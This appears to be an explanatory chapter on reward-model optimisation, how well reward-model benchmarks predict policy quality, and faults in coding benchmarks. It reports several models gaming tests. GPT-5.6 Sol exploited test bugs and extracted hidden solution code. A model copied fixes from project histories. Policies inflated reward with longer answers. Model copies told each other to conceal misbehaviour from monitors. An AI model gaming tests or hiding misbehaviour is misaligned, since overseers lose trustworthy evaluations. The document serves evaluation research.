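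Random errors alone would not explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then choosing answers with high proxy scores selects partly for noise. Each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score on average, but the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must have some other pattern, such as being largest on the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

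The gold model was itself a learned stand-in for people, so people could still dislike an answer that it scored highly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far designers should optimise when they have a given number of comparisons. They prove an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit. If p is 1%, this threshold is K = 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and K = 8.7 with 300,000, so thirty times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 28%.

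To test the predicted dependence on data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory simplifies by treating the gold rewards of different answers as independent, although similar answers usually deserve similar rewards. The limit also levels off and never falls, so it suggests where optimisation stops helping but not how much harm it does afterwards.

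### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Designers rarely have a gold model to check a reward model against, so they judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. The benchmark RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

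Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts the quality of the answers users would get. When they used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks. They then trained a language model with PPO using each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent, but all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good policies.

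The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Policies trained with these did much worse, even when the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results may hide a later decline like the one Gao and colleagues found.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy matters more for choosing answers than for training. Best-of-n depends only on which answer ranks first, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In a simple policy that stores a separate number for each answer, training raises an answer's number in proportion to

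probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often:

| Answer | True quality | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bad | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Good answer's lead over the average | 1 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

The less accurate model ranks the mediocre and bad answers in the wrong order, but at first it increases the good answer's number 63 times as fast as the accurate model does. Rescaling the scores would fix this case. It would not help if the accurate model also gave −1 to terrible answers that the policy almost never writes, because its scores would already cover a wide range but barely separate the common answers.

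Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls to one thousandth of its original value, the minimum time becomes ten times as long.

In their main experiment, another reward model again supplied the true reward. They trained five proxies and made a sixth that ranked every answer correctly but compressed the differences between scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the same language model on each:

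| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Correct ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Early on, training on one proxy gave better results than training on the true reward, much as a shaped reward can help a limited learner in Hungry Thirsty. With longer training, the policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner, and some got worse.

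After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is not a reason to prefer inaccurate models, because the experiment used only six reward models and the researchers built one of them to have perfect accuracy but low variance. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

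Other studies find that a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well a policy trained on it will perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench led to worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares policies trained on two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily for both policies, but one kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

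Better benchmarks may close part of the gap between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to ranking mistakes that would harm training. This usually predicts policy quality better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. But no fixed set of answers can fully predict how a reward model will score the answers a particular policy learns to write.

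### What passing a test establishes

For some tasks, designers can replace the reward model with an automatic check. If a language model writes code, a program can run tests on the code and give a reward of 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This reward is much easier to interpret than a learned score, since an average of 0.8 means 80% of attempts passed. But a pass shows only that the code produced the expected results in the cases the tests cover.

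The same kind of test serves as a metric in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests check whether the change solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether the maintainers of such projects would accept the changes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025, without knowing who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the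 strictness and inconsistency of the reviews.

The report's counts imply that the models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or about 56%. Subtracting the average gap that METR found leaves about 21% that the maintainers would have accepted, or 31% after adjusting for the 68% baseline for human work. By the adjusted figure, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 changes, but even if it were really 55%, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise only to about 38%.

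The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or did not solve the problem. Better tests could catch some of these faults, but not all, since maintainers also care whether the next programmer can understand the code. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after a review, and newer models might do better.

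### Three time horizons for one model

Models can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) saw this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

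METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, although it did not publish the rate. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
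| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is above the range where METR's tasks give reliable results. The widest interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of working time.

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards those four attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only counting cheating as success puts the model above the 50% mark for tasks of this length.

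Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing grade. Discarding the cheating attempts means assuming that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

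METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A model can also find a published solution instead of working one out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to a company blog post by Hyrax (2026), researchers at Cursor, which develops its own coding model, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When they blocked the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from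 87.1% to 73.0%.

These second-hand figures suggest that the model often looked up solutions it could have found itself. The 63% of successes that involved looking up a solution account for about 55 of its 87 percentage points, but blocking access lowered its score by only 14. If its other successes were unaffected, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the looked-up tasks without help. The original score overstated the model's ability, but by much less than 55 points.

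### Faults in the tests

Even an honest attempt can get the wrong grade. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's earlier models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | The tests require a function with a particular name, which the description never mentions |
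| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems, but the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. A model that failed every faulty problem could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. There may be more faulty problems, because OpenAI did not examine those its model usually solved.

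Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible, apparently because they had seen the solutions in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

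OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later found similar faults there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and that engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

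The faults can lower scores, when strict tests fail correct work, or raise them, when lenient tests pass incomplete solutions. The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models had already scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the total. Some of those passes may reflect incomplete work, and others memory, retrieval or a lucky guess.

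If designers used such tests as rewards, the faults would also affect what a model learns. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions would give a reward of 0 to correct work that uses another name, and a test that checks too little would give a reward of 1 to unfinished work. Training would then favour unfinished work on some tasks and guessing what the test contains on others.

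### When one test is both reward and metric

Designers of language models can repeat the CoastRunners mistake by training a model to pass a certain kind of test and then judging it by how often it passes. Suppose training changes a model's work like this:

| Result of an attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and passes | 30% | 45% |
| Wrong but passes | 5% | 35% |
| Fails | 65% | 20% |

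During training, the pass rate rises from 35% to 80%, while the share of correct work rises only from 30% to 45%. The share of passes that are correct therefore falls from 86% to 56%, which makes a pass weaker evidence of correct work. A designer who sees only the pass rate cannot tell this model from one whose passes are all correct.

Keeping the final tests out of training helps if the model has learned to satisfy particular tests. It helps less if the final tests have the same weaknesses as the training tests, for example because their writers also forgot to check unusual inputs. A more independent check looks for something the reward does not measure. For example, METR's maintainers could reject code that passed its tests but was hard to read. Cursor's restrictions made it more likely that a pass reflected the model's own work. METR also examined individual attempts, which showed how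 GPT-5.6 Sol had passed.

Such checks take more work than running tests, but they don't have to cover every attempt. If reviewers examined a random 100 of the passes in the last column and found 56 correct, the designer would know that the true share was probably between 46% and 66%, which is enough to rule out nearly all passes being correct. Reviewers make mistakes too, so it helps to include work of known quality, as METR did with changes that the projects had already accepted.

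An independent check can lose its value if it becomes part of the reward. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, because penalising signs of cheating there could teach a model to hide its intentions. Some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already involved one copy of the model telling another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outside evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
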